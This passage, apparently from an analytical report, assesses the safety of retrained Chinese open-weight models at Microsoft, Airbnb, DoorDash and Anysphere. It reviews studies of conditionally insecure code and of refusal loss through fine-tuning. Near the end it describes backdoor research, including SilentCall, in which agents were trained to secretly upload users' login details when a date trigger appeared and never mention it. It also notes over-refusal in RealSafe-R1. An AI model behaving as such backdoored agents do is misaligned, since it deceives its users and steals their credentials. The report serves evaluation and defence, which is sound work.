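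Harmless prompts that sound dangerous are far less common in ordinary traffic than in XSTest, but a hospital's traffic may contain many, since doctors ask about overdoses and poisons. The hospital can make a filter less strict, or switch it off for a toxicology ward. To reduce refusals trained into the model's weights, it would have to change the instructions it gives the model or retrain it again.

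### Do larger models benefit as much?

Wang and colleagues found that retraining improved safety less in larger models. The average share of safe responses rose by 54.5 percentage points in the smallest model and 27.7 in the largest. The larger models gained less mainly because they were safer to begin with. After retraining, the smallest model produced safe responses 90.3% of the time and the largest 96.1%.

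Part of the gain only restored safety that earlier training had removed. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model with its maker's own safety training scored 88.0% on the same tests, while the distilled R1 model of that size, which learned from R1's reasoning, scored 68.4%. Businesses that customise a model for other purposes can also accidentally weaken its refusals.

The RealSafe-R1 results are less favourable to large models. After retraining, the smallest model fully answered 6.6% of the harmful prompts from real users, and the share rose with each step in size to 31.8% for the largest. The small models did better mostly because they refused so much, and few institutions would want a model that refuses that often.

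Neither research group retrained the full R1, which has 671 billion weights, about 20 times as many as the largest model either group retrained. Zhang, Lei and colleagues did retrain it, and its accuracy in identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions rose by about 20 points, the largest gain among their seven models. But its largest improvement, 72 points, was in the category of inciting separatism, so the result is stronger evidence about compliance with Chinese rules than about weapons or fraud.

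Recognising a risk in a multiple-choice question is also easier than refusing to help with it. Across the seven models, the average refusal rate for risky questions rose from 60.5% to 68.9%. (The paper's text gives the increase as 18.39 points, but its table shows 8.39.) The share of harmful replies fell from 2.8% to 1.3%. Since that share was already low at the start, most replies that were not refusals must have been harmless by the benchmark's standard.

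### What Microsoft told the Senate

In May 2025 Senator Jacky Rosen asked Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about AI models from adversarial countries. According to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App*, Smith replied that Microsoft had been able to analyse DeepSeek's model and "change the code in the model" to "remove the harmful side effects". A summary of the hearing by Tiber Creek Group (2025) gives a weaker claim, that openness allows developers in general to make such changes.

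Smith was probably referring to MAI-DS-R1, which Microsoft released in April, according to its training-data summary (Microsoft, 2025). The word "code" is misleading, because Microsoft kept R1's architecture and retrained its weights rather than finding and deleting a harmful passage.

Readers can check the rest of the claim against Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*. Microsoft tested three models on roughly 3,300 questions in 11 languages about censored topics, and on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark.

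| | Original R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored questions answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Copyright requests that succeeded | 75.0% | 78.7% | 26.3% |
| Chemical and biological requests that succeeded | 35.7% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| Cybercrime requests that succeeded | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% |

The claim holds up well on censorship, at least on Microsoft's own test. Microsoft had R1 write the reasoning and answers for the training examples, which suggests R1 already knew a good deal about the topics it avoided. Perplexity's version answered nearly as many questions as Microsoft's, but Microsoft rated the answers less relevant, at 2.76 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.62 for its own model's.

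Microsoft's retraining made DeepSeek-R1 less likely to help with harmful requests, but the model still helped with some. The success rates imply that about 80 of the 320 requests asked for copyrighted text and that these account for just over half of the improvement. Without them, the success rate fell from about 34% to 19%. The improvement was smallest for cybercrime requests, but the rates suggest there were only 52 of these, so this may be partly due to chance.

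Microsoft also graded the reasoning traces. The original R1 produced harmful traces for 50% of the chemical and biological requests and harmful final answers for 36%. MAI-DS-R1 produced harmful traces for 17% and harmful final answers for 14%.

R1 1776 shows that removing political censorship need not make a model much more willing to help with crime. It answered about 13 more of the 320 harmful requests than the original R1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Perplexity's model card covers only the company's own tests of censorship and reasoning, so a buyer would have had to rely on a competitor for the harmful-request results.

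The card gives no results for jailbreaks or for conditional defects, which can survive retraining. In it, Microsoft warns that R1's earlier limitations remain, "including security considerations", and that the model may be vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Microsoft tells developers to add filters and monitoring, and its own cloud service applies a filter to MAI-DS-R1 by default. It also says the model is not intended for medical advice. Smith's assurance to the senators was therefore much broader than anything Microsoft told its customers in writing.

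### Keeping up with new models

MAI-DS-R1 has the same knowledge cutoff as R1, and Microsoft's retraining does not carry over to DeepSeek's later models. By January 2026, OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* listed the model as unavailable because no host had served it through the marketplace since December 12, 2025. Customers who had downloaded the weights could keep using them, but those who rented the model through OpenRouter had to find another model, and any safety tests they had done on MAI-DS-R1 would not apply to the replacement.

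An intermediary that wants the same protection in a newer model has to repeat the retraining and the tests. Wang and colleagues used just a thousand examples, but they released them only for non-commercial research, so a software company could not simply use them in a product. The reasoning in those examples also came from R1. Examples seem to work best when they match a model's usual way of responding, so the company would probably do better to have the new model write its own.

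## Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor run customised Chinese models

Most companies that retrain an open-weight model want it to do their work better, and any effect on safety is a by-product. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, an unusually detailed public report on three such American companies, all of which use Chinese models: the rental platform Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform. During a seven-month investigation, the committees collected documents, written answers and briefings from all three.

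### What each company runs

Airbnb customises Alibaba's Qwen models. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models run in the United States on a service provider's computers, so Airbnb relies on that provider as well as Alibaba.

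At this scale, a small error rate affects many people. If Airbnb checked 300 summaries and found no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be 1%, which would mean 2,500 faulty summaries a day.

DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. It counted only families that had cost at least $5,000 to run, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so the figure leaves out smaller trials. A family can also contain several models, and each would need its own tests.

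Anysphere sells its retrained model under its own name. It launched Composer 2, a model that writes and edits code as an agent, in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. An outside developer worked this out within hours, according to the investor Tunguz. A user wrote in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* that the clue was a model name in a web address. The user also quoted Kimi's licence, which requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently.

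eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that, according to Moonshot, Anysphere had used Kimi under an authorised partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI. One of Cursor's founders called the omission a "miss". For customers, the missing information matters more than the commercial arrangement, because without knowing Composer 2's parent model, they could not look up tests of that model to learn how Composer 2 might fail.

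### What they have published about testing

Anysphere has published the most about how it customised its model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared possible starting models on their coding knowledge, their ability to predict Anysphere's own code, and their ability to keep track of a program's state. It then trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large collection of text, mostly code, and used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. On Anysphere's own benchmark, the resulting model, Composer 2, scored 61.3%, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5.

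The researchers also tested whether Composer 2 follows instructions, handles interruptions, and leaves code alone when a user has only asked a question. The last is a modest safety property, since an agent that edits files without permission can do damage. The main text describes no tests of how the model responds to harmful requests, jailbreaks or agent hijacking. It mentions refusals only in connection with scoring, because OpenAI's filters blocked eight benchmark tasks given to two of OpenAI's models and Anysphere scored those tasks as zero.

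Composer 2 can run commands and search the web, so someone could hijack it by planting instructions in a web page or code library that it reads. During training, Anysphere ran the agent in isolated virtual machines and routed its internet traffic through a service that restricted what it could reach. The same computing platform runs Cursor's cloud agents, but the researchers do not say which network restrictions apply to customers.

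Less is public about the other two. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) asked Airbnb whether it had evaluated the security of the weights before deployment and whether anyone had independently audited them for backdoors. The committees later reviewed internal evaluation records, so the investigation found some testing. However, IANS, Bot Mutiny and *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) report no safety test results or filters at any of the three companies.

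| | Airbnb | DoorDash | Anysphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models in use | Customised Qwen | 25 model families | Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 |
| Published tests | None in the press accounts | None in the press accounts | Coding ability and behaviour |
| Published filters or limits | US hosting | None in the press accounts | Isolated machines and network rules during training |
| Time needed to replace | Not reported | Up to six months for one model, almost none for most others | Not reported |

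Airbnb and DoorDash may well filter and test their systems thoroughly, but guests, drivers and business partners have no published failure rate by which to judge those systems.

### What hosting in the United States changes

In their letter to Airbnb, the committees distinguish between a company that sends requests to a developer's own service and one that runs the weights on infrastructure it controls. In the first case, customers' messages may pass through servers whose owner is subject to Chinese intelligence law. The committees accept in their report that a company that keeps the model on American servers is much less likely to send its users' data directly to China. The weights are only numbers and don't contact Alibaba, so Alibaba doesn't see what guests type.

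Airbnb still has to trust the security of the American service provider that processes the messages. An attacker who hijacked an agent with internet access could also make it send data abroad, regardless of where the server is.

A server's location does not affect what a model has learned. In October, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* described a Qwen model with "no memory of Tiananmen Square". The model would have the same gap on a server in Virginia, and an Airbnb guest who asked about a Beijing neighbourhood's history could encounter it. Any tendency to write insecure code in certain contexts would also remain.

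The chairmen's claims about model behaviour sometimes went beyond the evidence. Their letter cites tests in which DeepSeek-R1 answered nearly all malicious requests, then infers, without citing any test of Qwen, that Qwen has "identical structural vulnerabilities" because the same Chinese content rules apply to it. CAISI's results for DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 differed so much that a shared regulator is a poor predictor of how a model handles jailbreaks. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) goes further and describes open-weight models as lacking guardrails, although GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests without any filter.

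### How harmless business data can weaken refusals

A business can make a model less safe by training it on harmless data. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 support conversations in which staff answer every question. Every example rewards the model for starting to help immediately. This training changes the same weights that the developer adjusted to make the model refuse harmful requests, so it tends to make the model more likely to start helping with any request, including harmful ones that never appeared in the conversations.

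Qi, Zeng and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They trained two chat models on public collections of ordinary instructions, then tested them with 330 harmful requests. After training on one collection, Alpaca, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are now obsolete, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their age.

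A later experiment used data much closer to Airbnb's. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trained Llama 2 to summarise everyday conversations. The attack success rate for direct harmful requests rose from under 2% to about 23%. Training on school mathematics raised it only to about 3%. The increase depends heavily on the task, so a company can't assume its own data will have the same effect as someone else's.

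The researchers traced the problem to the first few word fragments of a reply. Refusal training mostly changes these fragments, and a model that begins to comply usually continues. Later training on harmless data also changes the opening fragments most, which is why it can undo refusals so easily.

Research from 2026 supports the same conclusion for newer models, though less directly. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the distilled R1 model was clearly less safe than an ordinary Qwen model, though training on R1's reasoning may not account for the whole gap. In the case Tse and colleagues describe, a handful of unrelated examples brought back suppressed knowledge. That case concerns a different safeguard, but it shows how little data may be needed to undo one.

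None of this establishes that Airbnb's or Anysphere's models refuse less than the originals, but it does mean that tests of the originals are weak evidence about the customised versions. According to eWeek, a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi model it started from. If the other three quarters came later, refusal rates measured on Kimi K2.5 could be badly out of date for Composer 2.

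In Unit 42's tests, the model's own refusals stopped most of the attacks that reached it. A company that trained away some of those refusals would have a much less secure system, even if it kept the same filter.

### Ways to keep the refusals

The simplest countermeasure is to mix safety examples into the business data. Some of the training examples then reward the model for refusing, so it no longer learns to help with every request. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun et al., 2023) found that training data with about 3% safety examples could substantially improve a model's safety. For the company with 20,000 support conversations, that would be about 600 examples.

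Their models had no refusal training, so the study shows that a few hundred examples can teach refusals but doesn't test whether they can preserve existing ones. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues added safety examples to ordinary data, the models became safer but did not fully recover their original refusals. Too many such examples also make a model reject harmless questions, as happened with RealSafe-R1. An Airbnb assistant trained this way might refuse to tell a guest how to kill the pilot light.

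Another approach limits how far training can move the model's weights or output. Qi, Panda and colleagues changed the training calculation to keep the probabilities of the first few fragments in a reply close to the original model's, while letting later fragments change more freely. With the same conversation data, the attack success rate fell from about 23% to about 3%, and the quality of the summaries dropped slightly.

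This works because most of a summary's value comes after its opening. It may work less well on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before replying, because a refusal may arise at any point in that reasoning.

To keep reinforcement learning stable, Anysphere also penalised large changes to the model. Such penalties usually measure change from the model's state at the start of that stage. If Anysphere's did, it would have preserved whatever refusals remained after the earlier training on code, but could not have restored any already lost.

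Neither method removes the need to test the customised model. The company would have to send the model the same harmful prompts, jailbreaks and alarming but harmless questions before and after each change, and compare the results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that safety scores varied surprisingly even after seemingly trivial changes to the training setup. A company should therefore test the exact weights it plans to release, because an earlier version's good score may not carry over to a new training run with the same recipe.

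If DoorDash customised one model from each of its 25 model families four times a year and tested each version with 1,000 prompts, it would have 100,000 answers to grade annually. It would need an automated judge for most of them, and somebody would have to check its grading. DoorDash could sensibly reduce the work by running the full tests only on models that face the public or can take actions.

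### Six months to replace one model

DoorDash said that replacing one Chinese model, which is part of a larger system, could take up to six months. The company could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The difference probably comes from what a company builds around a model, such as instructions tailored to it and software that requires answers in a particular format. A replacement would also need its own filter settings and safety tests.

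The time it takes to replace a model affects safety. If someone discovered a serious defect in DoorDash's embedded model, the company might have to keep running it for months while it prepared another. In the meantime, it could filter for the known fault, restrict the model's access, or switch off the feature. A company can tolerate a longer replacement time if it has decided in advance which of these it would do.

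A developer cannot withdraw a model whose weights DoorDash has downloaded, and new licence terms apply only to later versions. Companies that rent models have less control and can lose access, as customers of Claude Fable 5 and OpenRouter's users of MAI-DS-R1 did.

The committees worry about dependence on newer versions. They point out that some recent Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Anysphere has already returned to the same source once, since Composer 2.5 is also based on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

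### Provenance records

The chairmen make 12 recommendations, including a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi on the first day. When researchers report a jailbreak or a defect in one model, a buyer such as a hospital could also search its records for products built on that model.

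Purchasing records can't show where these models came from. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so neither company's invoices would name Alibaba or DeepSeek. Companies would have to record a model's origin when they download the weights, then add to that record whenever anyone retrains or compresses them.

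However, a record of origin gives a buyer little information about quality. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released by September 2026 and found published safety results for 31. Nine of those 31 had results available by launch. A buyer who traced a product to its parent model would usually find no published safety results from the model's developer. The record would be far more useful if it also listed the intermediary's changes and the results of tests run after the last change.

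### The case for a federal ban and the case against

The committees also want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for federal use. In October, the Department of Homeland Security already ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their IT systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

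The best argument for such a ban is that testing cannot rule out a backdoor. An agency that handles military or intelligence data might reasonably refuse to accept that uncertainty when other models are available. The chairmen also cite Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread despite early warnings. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

The comparison with Huawei is imperfect. Huawei's equipment sat in networks that carried other people's traffic and needed its maker's support, while a downloaded model runs without its developer. DoorDash's estimates also suggest that most models are much easier to replace than radio towers. But models can be harder to spot than towers, because a company may not know which model is inside a product it bought.

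Companies that use or sell open-weight models defend them mainly on cost and choice. After Composer 2's launch, Tunguz argued that open models let start-ups compete with much larger firms, and that leading American open models were then eight months old on average, compared with seven weeks for Chinese ones. In August, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to federal purchasing rules that might exclude open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). All of them have money at stake, but the House chairmen investigating security risks also acknowledged in July that Chinese models offer lower costs, more customisation and an alternative to a few proprietary suppliers (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026).

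Researchers raise a different objection. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety depends on the whole system around a model. If he is right, a rule based only on the developer's country would reject a carefully filtered Qwen model and accept an untested American one. A ban on use by American companies also would not stop criminals from downloading the same weights. The committees cite an estimate that removing most of the refusals from the latest model by GLM's maker cost about $4,400. That is a reason to worry about the model's release, but altering one copy does not affect the copy on Airbnb's servers.

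The report has an open political purpose. The two Republican chairmen announced it in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) under the headline "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". Their committees' July press releases quote the same sentence of the letter to DoorDash differently. Federal policy should "scrutinize" companies' reliance on Chinese models in one version and "reduce" it in the other. China's state-run press also has an interest in the outcome, and Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven.

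The facts about the three companies are more dependable than the conclusions, because they come mostly from the companies' own statements to Congress. The companies had reasons to present themselves well, however. An account of 80,000 exchanges a day on American servers helps them do that, but it gives no failure rate.

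## Coding models that write weaker code for some users

A model's overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. When the model writes software, the harm can last because flaws stay in the customer's product after the conversation ends. Two American companies have reported that Chinese open-weight models write less secure code when the prompt mentions certain groups or clients, which, if true, is a conditional defect.

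### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The first report was CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, tested R1's raw weights to avoid any filters on DeepSeek's own service. It wrote 50 coding tasks on subjects such as databases, web pages and encryption. It added a phrase to the system message that described the client but was irrelevant to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

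CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the system message, for 250 runs per version and 30,250 in total. Another language model rated the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Compared with an analyst's ratings of 85 of the same answers, the rating model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to less secure code. R1 refused to write any code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning trace.

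In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for Uyghurs, using a longer prompt with several of these triggers. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but the site never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the panel. R1's websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but milder ones.

The effect extends beyond Chinese politics. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* (Tom's Hardware) reports that in CrowdStrike's tests, code for a supposed Islamic State system had nearly twice as many flaws as usual.

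### Booz Allen's test of five models

In May 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton tested four Chinese models and one American one, and published the results in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). The technical appendix lists eight tasks. Four involved writing new software, such as a payment page or an administrator's console. Three involved adding a feature to existing code, and one involved finding ten flaws that the testers had planted in a small application.

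Booz Allen used 27 settings to vary the client, most of them short phrases like CrowdStrike's. They included "for a United States federal agency" and neutral controls such as a local restaurant. Some tests used one of five longer descriptions, including one of an engineer at an American defence contractor who has to meet strict security standards. Key tests were repeated up to 15 times. Booz Allen scored the code with a scanner, a review by a language model and a search for known text patterns, according to the webinar published with *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*.

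The table shows how each model's vulnerability score changed when the client was a US federal agency. The refusal rates come from a separate set of tasks, in which US agencies wanted tools for work that the Chinese government would dislike. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* shows which rate belongs to which model.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusal rate on politically sensitive tasks |
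|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Kimi K2.5, which Anysphere used to build Composer 2, also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's. That is mildly reassuring for Cursor's customers, though Composer 2 could score differently because of Anysphere's later training.

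Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally and that it found no backdoors in the code. It still wants the US government to ban Chinese models from federal and critical infrastructure work. The company has a commercial interest here because it sells AI evaluation services and builds technology for the government. CrowdStrike, which sells security products, has one too.

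### Problems with Booz Allen's figures

Booz Allen counts 3,389 runs in its appendix and "more than 2,800" in its main report. It scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, or about 200 per model. If those were spread evenly, each model would have seven or eight scored runs per client setting. The comparison in the table may use more runs per setting, because Booz Allen repeated some tests. But it doesn't publish the number of runs behind each percentage or any confidence intervals, so readers can't calculate whether the differences are statistically significant.

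Booz Allen attributes the missing 2,373 runs to refusals, but the refusal rates it reports, which average 35% across the five models, are too low to explain that many. Even if all 3,389 runs had been politically sensitive tasks, split equally among the models, refusals would have removed only about 1,200. Either MiniMax received most of the runs or Booz Allen left many out for another reason.

If Qwen3-Coder refused simple tasks more often for one client than for another, the first client's scored programs would come from harder tasks on average, which could distort the comparison.

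The appendix also contains a claim about refusals that cannot be correct as written. To check whether the models object to military work in general, Booz Allen paired tasks about China with similar ones about Russia. It writes that every Chinese model refused the China version and completed the Russia version "in all cases". If so, DeepSeek's refusal rate would be 100% on the China tasks, or more than 50% on all the listed tasks, but its reported rate is 8%. Some of the China tasks, such as a messaging app for Uyghurs abroad, also have no Russian counterpart on the list.

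In the webinar, a Booz Allen researcher made a weaker claim, saying that the company's reported refusals were for prompts that a model declined "every time or almost every time". So the 8% might be the share of prompts that DeepSeek refused consistently. There is still good evidence of selective refusal, since CrowdStrike saw it in R1's weights, but it is much less common in DeepSeek V4-Pro than the appendix implies.

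It is also unclear where the models ran. Booz Allen's main report lists both cloud services and local copies among the conditions it tested. But Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* reports that, according to a company representative, the team reached the Chinese models online and did not run them on its own machines. If so, a host's filter, hidden instructions or compression could have contributed to the results. Lennart Heim, an AI researcher formerly at the RAND Corporation, told Fox News that Chinese models accessed this way may be more prone to bias. A software company that runs Qwen3-Coder on its own servers can't assume the 130% applies to its copy. CrowdStrike's results are more relevant to such a company because they come from the weights alone.

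### Detecting a rise from 19% to 27%

Suppose a software company wants to know whether one particular phrase raises a model's rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%. It runs the same tasks with and without the phrase. The number of runs it needs in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.19 and *p*₂ is 0.272. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.352 / 0.00672, or about 410 runs in each group.

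The formula assumes that runs are independent, but five answers to the same task will often share a flaw. A company would therefore usually learn more from adding tasks than from repeating a few.

With 250 runs per phrase, CrowdStrike had about a 59% chance of detecting a rise of this size. If its 19% baseline also rests on 250 runs, the Tibet result is just significant at the 5% level, and the true rise could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 percentage points. But CrowdStrike tested about 120 phrases, which at the 5% level would produce about six false alarms even if no phrase had an effect. Under a standard correction for that many comparisons, the Tibet result would not be significant on its own, and detecting a rise of this size would take roughly 1,000 runs per group.

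CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but it does not say in its report whether it corrected for testing many phrases. The best reason to think the effect is real is that the phrases it names, including Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, concern subjects that are politically sensitive in China. False alarms would be just as likely to involve a car manufacturer or a retailer.

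*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz, describes four approaches to repeating CrowdStrike's finding, none of which showed a noticeable difference. The first used 20 tasks with five runs each, or 100 runs per phrase. If CrowdStrike's rates were correct, a test of that size would detect the increase only about 28% of the time. The judge in that experiment also rated 85% of the code vulnerable when the prompt contained no trigger, which left little room for an increase. Another approach used 282 samples per phrase and a scanner instead of the judge, and would have had about a 64% chance of detecting the increase at the same rates. These results weaken CrowdStrike's case somewhat but are far from refuting it.

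The same formula roughly indicates which of Booz Allen's differences could be more than noise. The table below shows what equivalent changes from a 19% baseline would require, because Booz Allen's vulnerability score is not a percentage of flawed programs.

| Change | Equivalent rise or fall from 19% | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| +130% (Qwen3-Coder) | to 43.7% | about 50 |
| +20% (MiniMax M2.5) | to 22.8% | about 1,800 |
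| +5% (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | to 20.0% | about 27,000 |
| −18% (Claude Opus 4.6) | to 15.6% | about 1,900 |

Booz Allen scored 1,016 runs in total across all five models and all clients. Qwen3-Coder's increase is large enough that it may well be real. The other changes could easily be chance, so the claim that three of four Chinese models write worse code for the US government rests on one model.

Booz Allen's way of adding runs raises a further doubt. Its researcher said in the webinar that the test system automatically adds runs when early ones suggest a difference. This is a sensible way to find leads, but the final calculation should use only the new runs, because including the early ones makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

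### Explanations that do not involve sabotage

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association affected its coding. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Heim also finds deliberate sabotage "pretty implausible" and suspects a side effect of political training.

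Distraction may also explain the weaker code. Booz Allen found that when the client was a US agency, some models filled 70 to 150 lines of their reasoning with questions about Chinese policy, even for ordinary coding tasks. In one run, MiniMax quoted a rule against military work, then wrote the code anyway. The code tried to load six software libraries that did not exist.

The wording of a prompt can also affect code security for reasons unrelated to politics. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025), a study of AI-written browser extensions, found that more detailed descriptions greatly increased the rate of vulnerable code in most models. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical element at a time from prompts given to open models, and concluded that phrasing affects how secure their code is. A model may also write a more elaborate program for a government agency, which leaves more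 places for mistakes.

Booz Allen could test these explanations with data it seems to already have. Its settings included a Chinese government agency, a bank and a photographer, but its chart compares only two settings, a US agency and no client. If Qwen3-Coder's code was just as bad for the Chinese agency, hostility to the United States would not explain the flaws.

American models also write different code for different users. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) collected more than 35,000 programs from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. They described the user with one of 18 combinations of nationality, gender and experience. These descriptions lowered Gemini's rate of correct programs by an average of 1.54 percentage points and raised that of GPT-OSS by 3.4% to 5.7%. They found no consistent pattern in security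 flaws, but their tasks were programming puzzles, which offer fewer chances for a security mistake than a login page does.

Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that Booz Allen's prompts were unnatural because a real official would be unlikely to name their employer. Booz Allen replied in the webinar that start-ups often mention their government customers. Heim pointed out that the material an agent reads may identify the client even if the user doesn't, for example through a licence notice at the top of a code file.

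An accidental flaw is as dangerous to a software company as a deliberate one, but the cause matters when the company chooses a remedy. If political training causes the flaws, retraining the model to remove censorship might also improve its code, but neither Perplexity's model card for R1 1776 nor Microsoft's for MAI-DS-R1 includes a test of this.

### What filters miss and code scanners catch

A content filter is almost useless against this kind of defect, because neither a request for a login page nor code that omits the password check contains anything the filter would flag as harmful. A host could instead delete the client's name from each prompt, but an agent that reads the client's existing code would still find the name there.

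Code is easier to check than medical advice because the intermediary can test it before anyone relies on it, even without knowing what triggers the defect. Scanners search a program for dangerous patterns without running it. In an example from *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), Gemini wrote a program that sends users whatever file they name. The scanner CodeQL flagged it because nothing checked the name, so a user could request a private system file. Scanners can also find passwords written into the code, outdated encryption, and forms that let a visitor send commands to the database.

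Scanners are worse at detecting missing code. In the Uyghur website in CrowdStrike's research, a scanner might not flag any line, because the problem was a missing login check. A security test that tries to open the administrator's panel without logging in would expose the problem immediately. A company can write such tests from its own requirements, whichever model wrote the code.

Booz Allen writes that standard scanners missed the flaws it found, but the examples it gave Fox News, such as passwords written into the code and outdated encryption, are among the most common flaws scanners look for, and its own scoring relied partly on a scanner. Using several scanners would help, since Gupta and colleagues cite earlier research showing that evaluations with a single tool undercount vulnerabilities.

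Testing the code reduces the harm but not necessarily the inequality. If scanners and security tests caught 80% of vulnerable programs for every client, 3.8% of the programs for ordinary clients would still be vulnerable, compared with 5.4% for the Tibetan client. The tests also have to be designed to detect the right fault. Drug makers learned this when contaminated heparin passed the standard tests in 2007 and 2008. Booz Allen's researchers accept that scanning and repair can reduce the risk, but argue that the extra cost cancels out much of the savings from using a cheap model.

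### Behaviour that someone plants on purpose

Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer planted a coding defect in a model, but experiments have shown that it is possible to plant one. In 2024 Anthropic trained models to write vulnerable code only when a trigger, such as a particular year, appeared in the prompt. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the planted behaviour, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). One likely reason is that safety training corrects only how a model responds to the training prompts. If none of them includes the trigger, the hidden behaviour never appears, so the training does little to change it.

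In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) showed how this could work in an agent. They trained two small Qwen models on pairs of conversations about software tasks. In one conversation, the system date was before 2026 and the agent did its job. In the other, the date was in 2026 and the agent also ran a command that uploaded the user's login details. The agent's reply was identical in both.

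The trained models stole the details in at least 99.6% of test conversations dated 2026 and in at most 0.6% of the others. None of their replies in the main test mentioned the upload. The original model mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time when the researchers placed it in that model's history, so the poisoned models had learned not to mention it. Standard benchmarks did not expose the poisoned models. The larger ones' average scores over 18 benchmarks were within 0.6 percentage points of the original's.

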